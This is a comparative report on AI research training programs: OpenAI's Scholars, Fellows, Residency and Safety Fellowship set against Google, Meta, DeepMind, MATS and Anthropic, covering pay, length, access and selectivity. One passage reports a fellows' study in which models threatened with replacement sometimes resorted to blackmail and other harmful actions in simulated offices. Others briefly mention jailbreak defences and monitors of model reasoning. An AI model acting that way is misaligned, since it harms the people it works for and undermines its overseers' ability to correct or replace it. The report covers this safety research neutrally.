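# OpenAI's Scholars and Residency programs compared with other AI research training programs

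## OpenAI's training programs from 2018 to 2026

An AI research training program pays people who want to do AI research, but have not yet made a career of it, to train for a few months to a year and a half. Participants learn machine learning (building software that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules), usually with a working researcher as mentor, and most finish with a research project. A residency is a research post inside a company, usually with a salary and employee status. A fellowship is a funded research place for a fixed term, and in most AI safety programs the fellows are not employees of the host organization. A cohort is the group that goes through one round of a program together.

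The usual way into AI research was a doctorate, which takes years, and fast-growing companies wanted people sooner. When OpenAI announced its Residency, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said that many talented people want to contribute to AI but cannot find an easy way in, and that hands-on teaching can quickly give them the practical skills. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) cites estimates that only about 2,000 people worldwide can push forward research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Besides recruiting, some programs had other aims. OpenAI presented its first Scholars round as a way to change who works in the field, and other programs exist to increase the number of people working on safety.

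AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (making systems pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), robustness (keeping a system reliable under unusual or hostile inputs) and oversight (ways for people to check and correct what systems do). The boundaries are unclear, and in practice project supervisors decide what counts. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorted the projects of four safety fellowships by theme and treated each project as a bet on a research direction. Much AI research falls outside the definition, including most of what OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, has trained newcomers to do in the four programs it has run since 2018.

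### Scholars (2018 to 2021)

OpenAI announced the Scholars program in March 2018 (OpenAI, 2018). It offered six to ten people three months of paid, full-time study of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains many-layered neural networks. Applicants had to belong to a group underrepresented in science and engineering, hold US work authorization and live in a US time zone. They also had to be comfortable programming in Python and be able to follow an introductory article on calculus and another on linear algebra. They did not need a doctorate or a background in machine learning.

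Each scholar received $7,500 a month from June to August, $25,000 in Amazon Web Services credits, and a mentor. The mentor gave at least an hour of video calls a week, answered questions between calls, and helped design a project. OpenAI asked scholars to write a weekly blog post and finish an open-source project. Scholars worked remotely, though those in the Bay Area could have a desk at the office.

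The program was remote to serve its stated aim of improving diversity "in the field at large", though OpenAI also hoped that some scholars would join the company. OpenAI's Fellows program and the residencies at other labs required a longer commitment and some machine learning experience, and OpenAI noted that many people with families could not simply move to the Bay Area.

Nadja Rhodes, a software engineer who had come across machine learning while working at Microsoft, was one of the eight people in the first class, and her blog is a good record of the work. *OpenAI Scholar, Week 1* (Rhodes, 2018) describes her plan to build a system that would write song reviews. She began by collecting data on about 10,000 songs from the charts of Hype Machine, a site that aggregates music blogs. By August she had a dated plan for the last month. *OpenAI Scholar* (Rhodes, 2018) lists experiments with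 two neural-network designs for steering the text by sentiment, genre and sound, then a week for turning the model into something people could use. Her mentor, Natasha Jaques, helped her choose between designs and debug the training, and put her in touch with a researcher whose paper she was building on.

In mid-August, Rhodes (2018) doubted the genre labels she had gathered for her project two months before, and wondered whether better text generation would mean fake reviews, fake news and troll bots. Looking back in October, Rhodes (2018), in *Advice on OpenAI Scholars*, described 13 weeks of intensive self-study "with a touch of guidance". Scholars wrote their own syllabuses, and nearly all of them planned too much. She had not set aside test data (examples held back to check a trained model) early on, and by the final project her data had been altered too much to use for testing. She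 called the program "quite unstructured" and wished that OpenAI had done more to prepare scholars for the job market, but she still judged the summer worthwhile. Her account is specific about what went wrong, though it is only one person's, written for people thinking of applying.

Later rounds were longer and better paid.

| Class | Period | Monthly stipend | Total per scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
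| 2018 | June to August 2018 | $7,500 for 3 months | $22,500 |
| 2019 | February to May 2019 | $7,500 for 3 months | $22,500 |
| 2020 | February to June 2020 | $8,500 for 4 months | $34,000 |
| 2021 | October 2020 to April 2021 | $10,000 for 6 months | $60,000 |

The later classes were also harder to qualify for. For the second, OpenAI (2018) gave preference to people who could attend in person and added a guaranteed interview for a full-time job. For the third, OpenAI (2019) required two years of software engineering. By the fourth, OpenAI (2020) also wanted applicants to have a strong mathematical background, experience running an independent project, and a practical deep-learning course completed before the program began. The fourth class followed a set curriculum and got help finding work in the field, which addressed two of Rhodes's complaints. OpenAI still declined to sponsor visas.

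Safety was one of many subjects in the Scholars program. In the third class, according to OpenAI, one project measured the interpretability of models trained on CoinRun, a simple video game, and another tried to predict epileptic seizures from brain recordings. OpenAI (2021) listed AI safety, generative modeling and scaling laws (regular patterns in how models improve with size and data) among the topics of the nine people in the final class.

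### Fellows (from 2018)

The Fellows program ran alongside Scholars and brought people from other sciences into the company. It was closer to what is usually called a residency than to a fellowship. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) described a six-month apprenticeship for up to six people. Fellows spent the first two months studying a curriculum of key AI topics, learning about the company's projects and writing a research proposal. They spent the other four carrying out the proposal with a mentor, in a team working on a subject such as robotics or generative models.

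OpenAI paid Fellows at the level of selective Bay Area software internships, without naming a figure, and gave priority to applicants who could join full-time afterwards. Applicants did not have to belong to an underrepresented group. The program was for people changing fields and was separate from OpenAI's internship, to which OpenAI directed anyone in the middle of a degree. In its call for the February 2019 cohort, OpenAI sought interns who were near the end of a degree and already had a strong body of scientific work, to spend three months on a team's existing research.

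Hall (2018) reported in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* that the first cohort included people with expertise in theoretical physics and bioengineering. The second class included people with expertise in classical music, statistics and mathematics (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI also published part of its introductory curriculum as "Spinning Up in Deep RL", so people who never got a place could use some of the teaching. This free tutorial covers deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward.

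A few people took part in both the Scholars and Fellows programs. Christine McLeavey, a trained pianist with a physics degree who had also studied neuroscience and medicine, was a Scholar and then a Fellow in 2018. For people like her, the Scholars program served as preparation for the Fellows program.

### Residency (from 2022)

OpenAI merged Scholars and Fellows into the Residency, whose first cohort began in April 2022. In the original announcement, OpenAI said it wanted less coursework, more work alongside its teams on active projects, and a broader range of candidates. It also said that its mentorship programs had produced more than 20 full-time hires in three years, one in six of its technical staff. OpenAI made recruiting the Residency's declared purpose, calling it "a pathway to a full-time role at OpenAI".

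The other account comes from Jackie Hehir, the Residency's program manager, in an August 2024 information session that OpenAI (2025) later posted. Hehir said the Fellows program had recruited from neighboring sciences, Scholars had recruited people pursuing doctorates or other higher degrees, and a diverse research organization should recruit from both groups. The terms OpenAI published from 2018 to 2020 are better evidence of what Scholars was, and they do not match her description. They required applicants to belong to an underrepresented group but not to be enrolled in a degree program.

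The merger changed nearly every condition of the earlier schemes. Scholars had studied at home on a stipend, while residents worked in the San Francisco office as salaried employees with health insurance and a pension plan. OpenAI also began offering immigration support, which opened the program to people abroad. It replaced the condition about underrepresented groups with a promise of "a special effort" to hear from them. In its posting for the first cohort, OpenAI divided the places into two tracks, one for software engineers and one for researchers with a record in another science.

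By 2024 a single program centered on research had replaced the two tracks, and OpenAI had switched from fixed cohorts to rolling start dates because its teams' hiring needs changed too quickly. In the six-month program Hehir described, she matched each resident to a team, and a mentor from that team worked closely with the resident for the first 60 to 90 days, beginning with a starter project. The resident then took on a larger project that the team needed done, with presentations at the halfway point and the end. OpenAI had 10 to 20 residents at any one time and expected to take a little over 30 that year. Residents had to take leave from any academic post and could not be enrolled as students during the residency.

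Hart Andrin, a former resident who had come from hedge funds, described a typical project to the session, though not one of his own. A language model writes out the steps of a mathematical solution, and researchers train a second model to judge whether each step is correct. They then generate many solutions and keep the one that the second model rates highest. A resident on such a project would collect the data, train the judging model, measure the results and work out what to try next. Andrin advised residents to learn to get unstuck fast, because colleagues constantly change shared code and things break. The quickest way, he said, is often to find the person who made the change. Rhodes had one mentor and her own repository in 2018, whereas the resident's difficulty was keeping up with a large team. Andrin was speaking at a recruiting event for his own employer, which is a reason to discount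 his enthusiasm somewhat, but the working conditions he described are concrete.

Residents earned far more than the Scholars stipend. Lazarus reported in July 2025 that they were paid $210,000 a year, or about $105,000 for the six months, plus relocation help. The listing for the next round, OpenAI's *Residency 2026*, put base pay at $18,300 a month plus equity. That comes to $109,800 over six months, compared with $60,000 for the last Scholars class for the same length of time. Residents were still cheap for OpenAI compared with established researchers, to whom Meta was reportedly offering signing bonuses of more than $100 million, as Lazarus noted.

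The prospect of a job after the six months matters more to anyone leaving a career for the program, and OpenAI's language about it has weakened. In its March 2024 posting, OpenAI expected residents to become full-time contributors. On a copy of the Residency page from August 2025, OpenAI wrote, "For those Residents who perform well we extend full-time offers". Hehir had said that not every resident converted and that OpenAI did not aim for 100 percent. She also said that residents did not compete with one another for jobs, and that everyone who had received an offer had accepted it. Lazarus wrote that nearly every resident who performed well received an offer.

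In the 2026 listing, by contrast, OpenAI wrote that some residents "may be considered for full-time roles", depending on "performance and business needs". Under the earlier wording, good work led to an offer, but now a resident can do good work and still not get one if the company has no opening. OpenAI also called the program a "talent discovery engine", having earlier described it as a bridge into AI. These changes don't prove that fewer residents now get jobs, since OpenAI has published no conversion rate (the share of participants whom the host then hires full-time) for the 2026 round. The new wording may only reflect legal caution. Still, it is safer for applicants to plan on the written terms, in which OpenAI promises six months of pay but no job afterward.

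The 2026 round was open only briefly. One job board dates OpenAI's listing, *Residency 2026* (2025), to December 1, 2025, and another removed it on January 6, 2026. Granted AI, a funding database, found no open round in July 2026, and no later round had publicly appeared by early December 2026. The program may still be active, since members of OpenAI's user forum, in the thread *AI Researcher residency at OpenAI*, quoted a company statement that it opens places on a rolling basis as business needs change.

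### Safety Fellowship (September 2026 to February 2027)

The Safety Fellowship is the only one of the four programs devoted to safety. A resident interested in safety might be matched to a safety team, but the Residency exists to staff OpenAI's research. OpenAI (2026) announced the fellowship on April 6 as a pilot for external researchers, engineers and practitioners, running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Its stated purposes are to support independent research on safety and alignment and to develop new talent.

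OpenAI's priority areas for the fellowship include safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and misuse that could do severe harm. They also include ethics and privacy-preserving safety methods, which are somewhat outside the core of safety research. Each fellow has an OpenAI mentor and must produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. Applicants sent questions to a Constellation address, which suggests that the nonprofit handles some of the administration.

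OpenAI gave the pay in the application form. According to Scholars World, a scholarship listings site, the form's terms were $3,850 a week for full-time work, up to about $15,000 of computing a month, and support for several kinds of visa. The stipend would total about $81,000 over the program's 21 weeks. The weekly stipend is close to a resident's weekly salary, but a fellow is not employed and has no stated path to a job. Applicants didn't need a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience, but they had to code well.

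Fellows receive API credits, which pay for use of OpenAI's models through the same kind of connection that outside developers have, but they get no access to the company's internal systems. They can try to break the safeguards of a released model, build a test for dangerous abilities, or study the internals of an open-source model. Without internal access, they cannot inspect a model that OpenAI is still training or see how the company uses its systems in-house, unless a mentor shares information.

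Criticism of the fellowship centered on that limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two internal teams, one working on superalignment (keeping AI far more capable than people under control) and one on readiness for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI had disbanded a third, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. The Next Web described the fellowship as directing outsiders toward safety questions at arm's length, not as restoring the dissolved teams. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July, two months before the program began, OpenAI merged safety into its research organization and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving.

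The timing of the announcement is weak evidence about motive, because a program with a partner organization and an application process takes more than a few hours to arrange. The point about distance is stronger, because outside fellows can add papers, tests and trained people to the field but can't examine an unreleased model and argue for delaying it. Microsoft and Meta have also expanded their funding of outside research through grants, academic partnerships and residency-style programs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026).

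OpenAI had promised to notify successful applicants by July 25. By early December 2026, more than halfway through the program, no public announcement of the first cohort had appeared, so the number of fellows, their names and their projects remain unknown.

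## How the other programs are built

OpenAI's Scholars worked from home on a stipend, while its residents were employees. Its safety fellows, like the Scholars, are outsiders. Any organization that sets up such a program has to decide how closely to integrate its trainees, how long they stay, who picks their research question, whether they can use internal models, and whether they study AI in general or only safety. Google, Facebook, DeepMind, MATS (a nonprofit that trains safety researchers) and Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models) made different choices, and several of them later changed theirs.

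### Employee, outside fellow or student

Google launched the oldest program in this comparison, the Google Brain Residency, in October 2015. Residents spent 12 months working with researchers at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning team. The first group arrived in June 2016 and included both new graduates, in fields from computer science to neuroscience, and people with years of industry experience (Dean and Phillips, 2017, *Google Brain Residency Program*). It had 27 members, and a second class of 35 followed in July 2017 (Metz and Liu, 2017, *The Google Brain Residency Program*). By October 2018, Google had renamed the program the Google AI Residency because residents were now joining research teams outside Brain and, with that year's class, offices around the world (Google, 2018). By November 2019, it had grown to nearly 100 residents from nine locations (Meckley, 2019, *Highlights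 from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*).

A company that employs its trainees can give them most of what its own researchers have. Google's residents used its computing infrastructure and worked inside its teams, and Google sponsored visas for those eligible. Google also saw a year of each resident's work before deciding whether to keep them.

The risk is that a temporary employee becomes a cheaper version of a permanent one. Google had this problem with a separate scheme, its one-year Engineering Residency for software engineers. According to an internal presentation by Google employees, described in a 2021 Reuters report carried by NDTV, these residents received the lowest pay for their level, a smaller bonus and no stock, which left them behind other engineers by "the mid-tens of thousands of dollars". Nearly all of them got permanent jobs, but many found that the low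 starting salary held down their pay for years. Google said it worked to remove such gaps when it hired residents permanently, and it replaced the scheme with one that offered permanent employment. The presentation argued for better pay and concerned engineers, not AI researchers. Still, any residency that leads to a permanent job can have the same problem if the company bases the later salary on the earlier one.

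Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, employed its residents for a year. *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) Residency Program* offered a salary, relocation money and most benefits, including medical cover, but no stock, bonus or raises. It didn't come with a full-time job afterwards, though residents could interview for one like anyone else. Meta aimed the program at people who wanted to do a doctorate and needed research experience first. The terms suit someone who is going back to university anyway but are poor for someone giving up a career.

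Neither Google nor Meta seems to have published a notice closing its residency. The last Google entry in *Awesome AI Residency Programs* (dangkhoasdc, 2018), a list that a GitHub user has maintained since 2018, is for the 2020 class, with a deadline of December 19, 2019. According to the Reuters report, Google was still running an 18-month program for AI researchers in June 2021 and said it had no updates on the program's future. The closest current program is Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program*, a paid placement of 12 to 24 weeks. Applicants must be enrolled in a degree, which excludes the mid-career people Google's residency accepted. Meta's last documented class started in fall 2023.

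By contrast, DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, left its scholarship trainees at university. From 2017, it gave universities money to fund graduate students in AI and related fields. Most of the documented places were for master's degrees, and some were for doctorates. The money reached 26 universities in 13 countries, according to the Martingale Foundation's *Martingale Postgraduate Foundation Partners with Google DeepMind to Fund Scholarships*, and Google DeepMind puts the number of students in the hundreds.

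The scholarships were for people from underrepresented groups, but eligibility varied by university. Cambridge's scholarship covered all costs for women and Black students, according to Cambridge Trust's *DeepMind Scholarship*. DeepMind funded four master's places at Imperial in 2019 for women or students from ethnic minorities and later added doctoral places, according to Imperial College London's *New DeepMind scholarships create AI study opportunities for postgraduates*. Queen Mary University of London counted 26 scholars from 2019 on. Scholars also got a mentor from DeepMind and trips to conferences.

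A scholarship leaves the student with a degree that employers recognize and no tie to the sponsor. But the university does the teaching, and the sponsor's researchers only advise. Google DeepMind now describes its scholarship scheme in the past tense. After School Africa, a scholarship listings site, advertised the latest known round, which was for master's students in 2025. Google DeepMind has since funded British master's students through the Martingale Foundation, which supports people who could not otherwise afford postgraduate study.

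Most safety programs now fall between these two, with outside fellows working full-time with a lab's researchers. MATS, the largest, began as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. In late 2021 SERI ran a six-week trial in which participants rewrote and extended existing research posts under a single mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. According to MATS, the first full-scale round, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and seven mentors. SERI named at least 16 mentors for the next round, that winter.

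Open Philanthropy's grants show how MATS separated from Stanford. It gave $1,008,127 for the second cohort through another nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In its grant for the fourth cohort, it still described MATS as SERI's program. In the next grant, made after June 2023, it no longer mentioned SERI and named a different partner, AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* then records $3,382,029 paid to MATS as an independent organization. Because MATS doesn't belong to an AI company, its fellows can work with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or a small nonprofit, and no single employer controls admission.

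Anthropic began a fellowship in March 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It told applicants they would "not be officially employed" but would work full-time with its researchers. Anthropic says more than 200 people had taken part by fall 2026. A company can expand a fellowship this quickly partly because it does not have to find a permanent post for each fellow. Constellation, the Berkeley nonprofit that also works on OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, handles applications and runs the Berkeley workspace. OpenAI appears to have copied Anthropic's design closely, since its fellowship pays the same $3,850 a week and provides the same computing budget of about $15,000 a month.

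Under this arrangement, Anthropic could not sponsor visas for its 2026 cohorts, so fellows needed their own right to work in the US, the UK or Canada. MATS arranges US visas, and if people can't get one, it can often place them in its London office. Its stipend for the round that starts in January 2027 is $6,400 a month, or nearly $1,500 a week, which is under 40 percent of Anthropic's. But MATS also covers housing, meals and travel, which narrows the gap considerably in Berkeley or London.

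### How long the program lasts

A year gives a newcomer time to learn the tools, fail at one project and start another. Google compared its residency to a year in a master's or doctoral program. Residents spent two weeks on orientation and introductory classes, then did a one-week project while they were matched with longer projects and mentors. In 2019 Google added an option to stay for up to 18 months, which Meckley said was meant to improve residents' experience and results. Meta let residents stay for up to a second year if the project was going well.

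Many people may need less than a year to become productive. Dean and Phillips counted 21 papers that Google's first residents had submitted to conferences within seven months. Most of those papers had experienced co-authors, though, and the residents had more computing power than almost any university could offer.

The safety programs are shorter, and MATS divides the time into stages. In summer 2022, SERI had participants read about alignment for about ten hours a week over four weeks, then try working with a mentor in a two-week research sprint. Those who did well went to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time research. SERI paid $6,000 for the training and sprint and $16,000 at the end, plus accommodation.

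MATS now has a selection stage after its main program of 10 to 12 weeks, when fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. In recent cohorts, about 80 percent of applicants received it, according to MATS. For the extension that follows its autumn 2026 round, MATS arranges $7,680 a month for living costs and housing and $8,000 a month for computing. A fellow who gets an extension spends roughly eight to fifteen months in the program in total, close to the length of a Google residency.

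Running the program in stages limits the loss when a fellow and a mentor turn out to be a bad match, and it lets people try research without giving up a year. It also leaves room for more people. The summer 2026 round had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and from autumn 2026 MATS has run three rounds a year instead of two. But stages also create uncertainty, because a fellow who leaves a job for MATS has an income for about three months and must qualify for further funding. Ten weeks is also very little time to find a question, test it and write up the answer.

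Anthropic cut its fellowship from six months to four after making the program permanent. In November 2026 it opened its new Residency to senior people, with placements of six weeks, three months or six months. A professor or company founder can fit in six weeks much more easily than a year.

### Who picks the research question

Google left much of the choice of project to its residents, who could pick one from a list or propose their own. They could have several mentors, who changed as the work did. In a testimonial that Google published to attract applicants, Sam Smith, a physicist in the 2017 class, wrote that he had "complete control" over his research. At Meta, residents and mentors looked for a problem that interested both. Moritz, the residency's program manager, quoted Meta researcher Adina Williams telling future residents that they would be "the main driver" of their projects and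 would have to work out for themselves what help they needed.

This kind of freedom trains people to judge what is worth doing, which is a hard part of research. It also wastes time when a newcomer judges badly, as Nadja Rhodes did with her test data when she was an OpenAI Scholar.

In its 2022 call for applicants, SERI said that mentors' time was the scarcest resource and that working one-to-one with a mentor was the fastest way to learn alignment theory. It would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one who would take up a mentor's time. For the first few months, it generally preferred participants to work on their mentor's research agenda, where they could also be useful as assistants. SERI also thought that nobody yet knew which approach to alignment would succeed, so it wanted mentors with many different agendas to keep the field from depending on any single one.

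MATS has kept the emphasis on mentors. It groups fellows into streams, each led by one or more mentors, and lets each stream set its own rules. In one stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In another, on the theory of trustworthy AI, the fellow and the mentor try to agree on a topic by the second week. In the largest stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organizations pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some out before ranking them. Anthropic also uses pitches in its own fellowship, and fellows then shape the project with the mentor.

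OpenAI's safety team also runs a MATS stream. According to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, there are 18 possible mentors, and most fellows will work with one or two of them on a project within the mentor's current research. Topics include scalable oversight (supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors), interpretability and resistance to attack. One suggested project is a program that approves or refuses an AI agent's requests for wider permissions. Applicants' interests need to overlap with a particular mentor's, which matters more than general enthusiasm for safety. Besides the Safety Fellowship, the stream is a second way to work with OpenAI on safety, and fellows may be able to extend their time in it.

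How much freedom participants should have depends largely on the length of the program. A resident with a year can recover from spending two months on a bad idea, but a MATS fellow would have almost no time left. Short programs therefore have good reason to start from the mentor's questions, but they also spread established researchers' views about what matters. An extension gives fellows time to develop their own direction.

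### Access to internal models

When Google started its residency, the advantages of working inside the company were mainly computing power, code and colleagues. Companies now guard their unreleased models most closely, and most outside fellows cannot use them. Anthropic's fellows "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public APIs, much as OpenAI's safety fellows do.

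Companies have a security reason to keep fellows off their internal systems. Fellows who haven't used secret material also need less clearance to publish, and other researchers can repeat their experiments. Some questions are even easier to study from outside. In one project that Anthropic describes, fellows put 16 leading models from several companies into simulated offices, where the models could send email and read sensitive files. When threatened with replacement, or given goals that conflicted with the simulated company's, models from every developer sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmail. The project required access to competing companies' models, which no company's internal systems would have provided.

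A company can also use fellows' work in its own safeguards. An Anthropic fellow developed a method that needs only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). Anthropic calls the method a key component of the protections it used to release models under ASL-3, a stricter level of its safety rules. This partly answers the criticism that OpenAI's fellowship keeps outsiders too separate from the company, but not the objection about unreleased models.

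MATS has no models of its own to share, so fellows' access to models depends on their mentor. OpenAI's stream includes studies that use "production data", or data from systems in actual use, to build tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. Such a project would require OpenAI to share at least some of that data with fellows, which would go beyond the published terms of its Safety Fellowship.

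Anthropic gives more access to people it pays more. In the November 2026 Residency, participants work with frontier models (the most capable ones) and receive the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or $175,000 to $250,000 for six months. Anthropic seeks professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers, and doesn't require a background in machine learning. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting, for philosophers, lawyers, economists and other scholars, offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months and access to internal evaluation tools. An ordinary fellow earns about $65,000 in the same time. The scholars test and improve Claude in their own fields, which would be hard with public tools alone. Still, an applicant who wants to study Anthropic's systems from the inside can't judge a position's access by the title "fellow" and needs to read the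 terms.

### AI in general or safety

Google and Meta let residents work on almost anything their research groups did. Some projects were close to safety research. One at Google taught robots to avoid situations they could not recover from, and Meta (2022) described a resident who worked on how chatbots respond to abusive messages. Others in the same Meta class worked on generating video from text, predicting the properties of molecules and teaching robots to load a dishwasher. A general program can draw on every researcher in the company as a mentor, and it suits people who don't yet know what they want to study. But it is a poor way for a funder to get more safety researchers, because nothing steers residents toward safety.

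A program restricted to safety directs its participants toward safety work from the start, but its scope tends to widen over time. SERI trained people in alignment theory. MATS now has seven tracks, including policy, computer security, biosecurity and one for people who want to found organizations. All of these concern risks from AI or closely related dangers.

Anthropic's fellowship no longer focuses exclusively on safety, as Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* noted. In its posting for cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic said the fellowship was designed to "accelerate AI safety research". By July, Anthropic (2026) described the purpose as fostering "AI research and engineering talent" and offered five workstreams: safety, security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. Constellation supports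 the fellows in safety and security, while Anthropic supports those on projects that make models more capable. All of them applied through the same portal, which Anthropic planned to split.

The wider Anthropic Fellows program may still serve safety, since the same technical skills are useful in safety and other research, and fellows may change direction later. But funders and applicants can no longer tell from the program's name alone whether a fellow worked on safety, and need to check the fellow's workstream.

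Anthropic has also reused the word "residency". Its *Resident* posting, from around 2022, offered newcomers to machine learning 6 to 12 months with salary, equity and benefits, much as OpenAI's Residency did. The 2026 program of the same name is for people with established careers who want to move into work on making AI safe and beneficial, and several of its listed mentors lead alignment teams.

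### The programs side by side

"Not stated" means that the organization's published terms do not settle the point.

| Program | Years | Length | Status | Pay | Subject | Access to internal systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Scholars | 2018–2021 | 3 to 6 months | Outside scholar | $7,500 to $10,000 a month | Deep learning | Not stated; cloud credits in 2018 |
| OpenAI Fellows | From 2018; merged into the Residency in 2022 | 6 months | Apprentice in a company team | Level of selective software internships | AI in general | Worked on team projects |
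| OpenAI Residency | From 2022; latest listing December 2025 | 6 months | Employee | $18,300 a month plus equity | AI in general | Yes |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 2026–2027 | 21 weeks | Outside fellow | $3,850 a week | Safety | No |
| Google Brain, later Google AI, Residency | From 2016; last documented class 2020 | 12 months, later up to 18 | Fixed-term employee | Not stated | AI in general | Yes |
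| Facebook, later Meta, AI Residency | From 2018; last documented class 2023 | 12 months, up to 12 more | Fixed-term employee | Salary and benefits, no stock or bonus | AI in general | Yes |
| DeepMind scholarships | From 2017; last documented round 2025 | Length of a degree | University student | Study costs and living support | AI and related fields | No |
| SERI MATS | 2021–2023 | 14 weeks in summer 2022 | Outside fellow | $22,000 plus housing in summer 2022 | Alignment | Depended on mentor |
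| MATS | Independent since about 2023 | 10 to 12 weeks, then 6 to 12 months for some | Outside fellow | $5,000 to $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel | Safety, security and governance | Depends on mentor |
| Anthropic Residency (newcomers) | About 2022 | 6 to 12 months | Employee | Salary and equity | Machine learning, including safety | Not stated |
| Anthropic Fellows | From 2025 | 6 months, now 4 | Outside fellow | $3,850 a week | Safety at first, now five workstreams | Mostly public tools |
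| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellows | 2026 | 4 months | Fixed-term fellow | $100,000 to $167,000 in total | Claude's reasoning in law, philosophy and other fields | Frontier models and internal evaluation tools |
| Anthropic Residency (senior people) | From 2026 | 6 weeks to 6 months | Paid fixed-term resident | $350,000 to $500,000 a year equivalent | Making AI safe and beneficial | Frontier models |

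## How to compare the programs' selectivity

The usual measure of selectivity is the acceptance rate, the number of people admitted divided by the number who applied. OpenAI published both numbers for its first two classes of Scholars. In 2018, more than 700 people applied for eight places, so the rate was at most 1.1 percent. In 2019, OpenAI chose eight of 550 applicants, or 1.5 percent. MATS has given rates without the counts behind them. Its rate was 33 percent in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3 percent in summer 2025.

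Google, Facebook and Anthropic do not seem to have published applicant totals for their programs, nor does OpenAI seem to have done so for its Residency or Safety Fellowship. DeepMind's scholarships had a different pool of applicants at each university, so a single acceptance rate for all of them would mean little.

| Program and round | Places | Applicants | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Scholars, 2018 | 8 | More than 700 | 1.1% at most |
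| OpenAI Scholars, 2019 | 8 | 550 | 1.5% |
| MATS, summer 2022 | 31 | Not stated | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | About 100 | Not stated | 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage |
| OpenAI Residency, 2024 | A little over 30 | No public figure | Unknown |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026 | No public figure | No public figure | Unknown |
| Google residency, 2016 | 27 | No public figure | Unknown |
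| Google residency, 2019 | Nearly 100 | No public figure | Unknown |
| Facebook residency | Not stated | No public figure | Unknown |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2025 to fall 2026 | More than 200 | No public figure | Unknown |

Class size is a poor substitute for the missing numbers. With 30 places a year, the Residency would need more than 2,600 applicants to match the Scholars program's 2018 acceptance rate. Hehir, the Residency's program manager, called it "a very popular application" at OpenAI's information session in 2024 but did not say how many people applied.

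### Who counts as an applicant

In its summer 2025 round, MATS admitted 4.3 percent of the people who applied at the first stage and about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. These rates imply that about 61 percent of first-stage applicants completed every stage (4.3 ÷ 7). Because the 7 percent figure is rounded, the share could be anywhere from 57 to 66 percent.

Some of the other 39 percent probably gave up, but MATS may have rejected others partway through. In the round that starts in January 2027, only applicants who pass the first form can take the later tests. If the same was true in 2025, then 7 percent overstates the chances of someone who is about to apply and intends to finish, and the right figure is between 4.3 and 7 percent. MATS's advice to applicants gives a range of "about 4–7%" but doesn't explain the two ends.

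OpenAI reviewed all 700 applications for its 2018 Scholars class, so that figure is most comparable to MATS's first-stage count. On that basis, MATS admitted nearly four times as large a share of its applicants in 2025 as OpenAI did in 2018. Using MATS's 7 percent rate instead would overstate the difference as a factor of six.

The number admitted can also be misleading, because OpenAI's count of eight Scholars includes only those who took part. If OpenAI had made ten offers and two people had declined, the acceptance rate would have been 1.4 percent.

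The effort required to apply also affects the acceptance rate. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) shortened its first form so that most people could finish it in one to two hours. For the January 2027 round, it asked applicants to set aside a few hours for tasks that included two long answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. If a shorter form attracted 50 percent more applicants, none of them strong enough to get in, the rate would fall from 4.3 to 2.9 percent even though the program admitted the same fellows.

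A program's acceptance rate for one round understates the chances of the many people who apply more than once or to several programs. MATS says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied numerous times. If 1,000 people all apply to the same five programs, and each program has 40 places, each has an acceptance rate of 4 percent. But if nobody takes two places, 200 people, or 20 percent, get in somewhere.

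### How eligibility rules change the pool

OpenAI restricted the 2018 Scholars class by background and location but did not ask for machine learning experience. MATS accepts all nationalities, and roughly half of its fellows are international, but it expects applicants to already know the field of AI safety.

These differences can change the acceptance rate a lot even if the standard stays the same. Suppose two hypothetical programs have ten places each, and the same 100 capable people apply to both. The first has no entry requirements, so another 900 people apply who have little chance. The second asks for proof of programming skill, and only another 100 apply. Both programs pick the same ten people, but the first accepts 1 percent of its applicants and the second accepts 5 percent.

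A rule that keeps out capable people also raises the acceptance rate, and in that case the competition really is weaker. A work permit requirement like Anthropic's does this because it is unrelated to talent. A high rate can therefore come from a rule that keeps unsuitable people from applying or one that shuts out capable ones, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

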